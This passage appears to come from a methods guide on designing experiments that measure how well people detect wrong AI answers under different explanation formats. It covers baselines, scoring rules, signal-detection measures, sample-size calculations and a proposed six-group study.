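A comparison needs two baselines, one with the AI's answer but no reasoning and one with no AI. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with both, in which 102 people judged from photographs whether meals exceeded a given share of fat. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendation and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. Without the recommendation-only group, the explanations would have seemed to add 28 points, when 22 of those came from the recommendation. The group without AI is also needed to measure over-reliance.

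Every group should have the same time limit per answer, and the software should record how long people spend on each one. Otherwise a format could do better only because people spent longer on it.

### Test the real task and pay for it

A proxy task stands in for the job that people will actually do. In explanation research, the proxy task is often to predict what the AI will decide. Buçinca and colleagues ran their meal experiment in this form too, with 183 other people. The AIs were simulated, and each gave as its explanation either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

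| | Predicting the AI's decision | Judging the meal with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake, ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

In the prediction task, performance did not differ, and people's preference was the reverse of their preference in the real task. In the real task, people did worse on the AI's mistakes when they had the explanation they preferred. Experimenters should therefore ask participants to accept or reject answers. They can ask about preferences at the end, since people may refuse to use a display they dislike, but preferences can't show which display exposes more errors.

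Extra questions can change how people behave. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. Asking for the faulty step could have a similar effect, so the question should come after the verdict. Experimenters could also leave it out for some participants to see whether the verdicts change.

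Participants also need to know what counts as a good decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI. Only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition. For someone checking answers, this information includes how many answers are wrong and what each kind of mistake costs. She should flag an answer when

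chance that it is wrong > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a missed error and a false alarm carry the same penalty, a checker should flag anything more than 50% likely to be wrong. If the penalty for a miss is three times as large, the threshold is 25%. Participants who don't know the penalties have to guess them, and a difference between formats could come from different guesses. Hullman and colleagues recommend using the same penalties to pay participants and to evaluate them.

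To measure confidence, they recommend a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Under one such rule, a checker reports the probability that an answer is wrong, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right). A checker who thinks the probability is 0.7 can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she reports 0.7, and 0.30 if she exaggerates and reports 1.

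### Report suspicion separately from skill

A comparison should report sensitivity, false alarms, localization and confidence separately, because a display can change one without changing the others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues gave models increasingly detailed accounts of how a recommendation had been checked. Together, the models caught at least 99% of the planted errors both with no account and with a detailed one, but one model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%.

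Signal detection theory has a measure for this readiness to flag, called the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means that a person flags readily, and a positive c means that they need more convincing. Anderson's spiritualist and skeptic had almost the same d′, but their c values were −0.68 and 0.57, respectively. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of people working with AI should report both d′ and c, because accuracy and agreement with the AI can hide a change in the threshold.

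### Work out how many people and problems are needed

Suppose people flag 75% of wrong answers with one format and 85% with another. Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and accept a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. The number of independent judgments of wrong answers needed for each format is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

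or about 250. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80%. Smaller differences need far more data, about 900 judgments per format to tell 80% from 85%.

Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all the variation in judgments that comes from differences between people. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the usual correction, in which m is the number of judgments per person:

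design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The experimenter multiplies the required number of judgments by this factor. If each person judges ten wrong answers and the ICC is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 250 judgments become 475 and the experiment needs 48 people per format.

| Wrong answers judged by each person | Design effect | Judgments per format | People per format |
|---|---|---|---|
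| 1 | 1.0 | 250 | 250 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 350 | 70 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 475 | 48 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 725 | 37 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 1,225 | 31 |

Having each person judge 40 wrong answers instead of 20 doubles their work but reduces the number of people needed by only six. At this ICC, 25 people would not be enough however many answers they judged. The loss of information can be much larger. *The story vs the storyteller*, a study of patients' video stories, calculated that its 1,152 ratings would provide only as much information as 67 to 92 independent ones at an ICC of 0.5 to 0.7.

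A pilot study can supply a realistic estimate of the ICC. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) used pilots and simulated experiments to choose a sample size of 55 people per condition to detect a ten-point difference in average accuracy. Many studies of language systems have used far fewer people. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design at one conference in 2019, with three raters and 100 items, was likely to miss any difference smaller than about a fifth of the rating scale.

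The experiment also needs enough problems, because a tree may help a lot with some and not at all with others. If the benefit has a standard deviation of 20 points across problems, the choice of problems alone gives the average benefit a standard error of 6.3 points with ten problems (20/√10) and 1.8 points with 120. Detecting a ten-point benefit with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 3.6 points, so the experiment needs at least 32 problems, even with unlimited participants.

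### Give each person one format

In a within-participant design, everyone uses every format. Differences in skill between people largely cancel out, so the experiment needs fewer participants. But habits carry over from one format to another. Someone who has learned from a tree to ask whether the subquestions are sufficient may ask the same about the next prose solution, which makes the two formats look more alike. Varying the order of the formats spreads this effect across them but doesn't remove it.

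In a between-participant design, each person uses one format throughout. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that this is the more efficient way to estimate the overall effect of an aid when few participants are available. If results steadily improve or worsen as people gain experience with the aid, randomly assigning it to each decision gives a biased estimate. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with the effects of repeated use.

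Wang and Baiocchi split the overall effect of an aid at any point into its immediate effect on a first-time user and the effect of having used it before. For example, a display might raise sensitivity by eight points at first, but a month of use might lower it by six, for an overall gain of two. To measure the two parts, they propose having some people start using the aid late and others stop early. The people who stop also show whether using the aid has made them better or worse at working without it. The analysis covers systems that recommend a single decision, though Wang and Baiocchi expect the same ideas to apply to language models. A first comparison of formats can leave out the late starters, but a company that plans to use a display for years should include them.

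### An experiment with four formats and one time limit

One design that combines these choices uses 120 questions about short documents, such as a longer version of the town's transport report. Each question has two solutions of about 40 steps, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The wrong solutions are split equally among calculation slips, misread quantities, missing subquestions, faulty combinations and the model's own mistakes.

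Six hundred people who have passed a short reading and arithmetic test work in six groups of 100. All of them can open the full document.

| Group | What they see with the question |
|---|---|
| Prose | The AI's answer and all the steps as continuous text, with the cited passages |
| Subquestion tree | The AI's answer and the same steps as a fully open tree, with the same passages |
| Evidence alone | The AI's answer and the same passages, without the steps |
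| Expandable tree | The AI's answer and the top level of the same tree; steps and passages open on request |
| Answer only | The AI's answer |
| Unaided | No AI answer; they work out their own |

Each person gets 20 different questions and at most three minutes for each. A pilot should confirm that most people can read only about half the steps in that time, since an expandable tree has little purpose if they can read everything. In the five groups that see an AI answer, ten of the 20 answers are wrong, two for each kind of fault. Participants know that half are wrong and that misses and false alarms count equally against them. They give a verdict and a probability for each answer. If they flag the answer as wrong, they then choose the fault from a list that includes "a question is missing" and "the answers are combined wrongly".

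The main result is the share of wrong answers that checkers flag. Before collecting data, the experimenters commit to three comparisons: the open tree with prose, evidence with prose, and the expandable tree with the open one. Making three comparisons increases the risk of a false positive, so each uses a stricter significance level of 1.67%. This raises the number of independent judgments needed per format from 250 to 330. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.9 gives about 630, and allowing for variation between problems increases that to about 960, or 96 people per group.

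| Format | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Prose | Neither the open tree nor evidence does better, and the data rule out a gain of ten points for either |
| Subquestion tree | People flag more wrong answers than with prose, have a higher d′ and locate more of the errors |
| Evidence alone | People flag more wrong answers than with prose and have a higher d′ |
| Expandable tree | People flag more wrong answers than with the open tree, have a higher d′ and open the faulty branch more often than chance would predict |

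If the evidence format wins, the written reasoning did harm, because the prose group had the same passages. Unless the expandable tree beats the open one, its success could come from the tree structure alone rather than from hiding the detail. If a format only makes people more suspicious, raising sensitivity and false alarms together while d′ stays the same, the result doesn't favour any format. If no format beats the bare answer, three minutes is too short for any of these displays to help with solutions of this length.

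Evaluators might also catch more calculation slips with the open tree than with prose, but fewer missing subquestions. In that case, the results for the model's own mistakes should get the most weight, because they reflect the mixture of errors an evaluator would face. With 200 judgments per group for each kind of error, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more.
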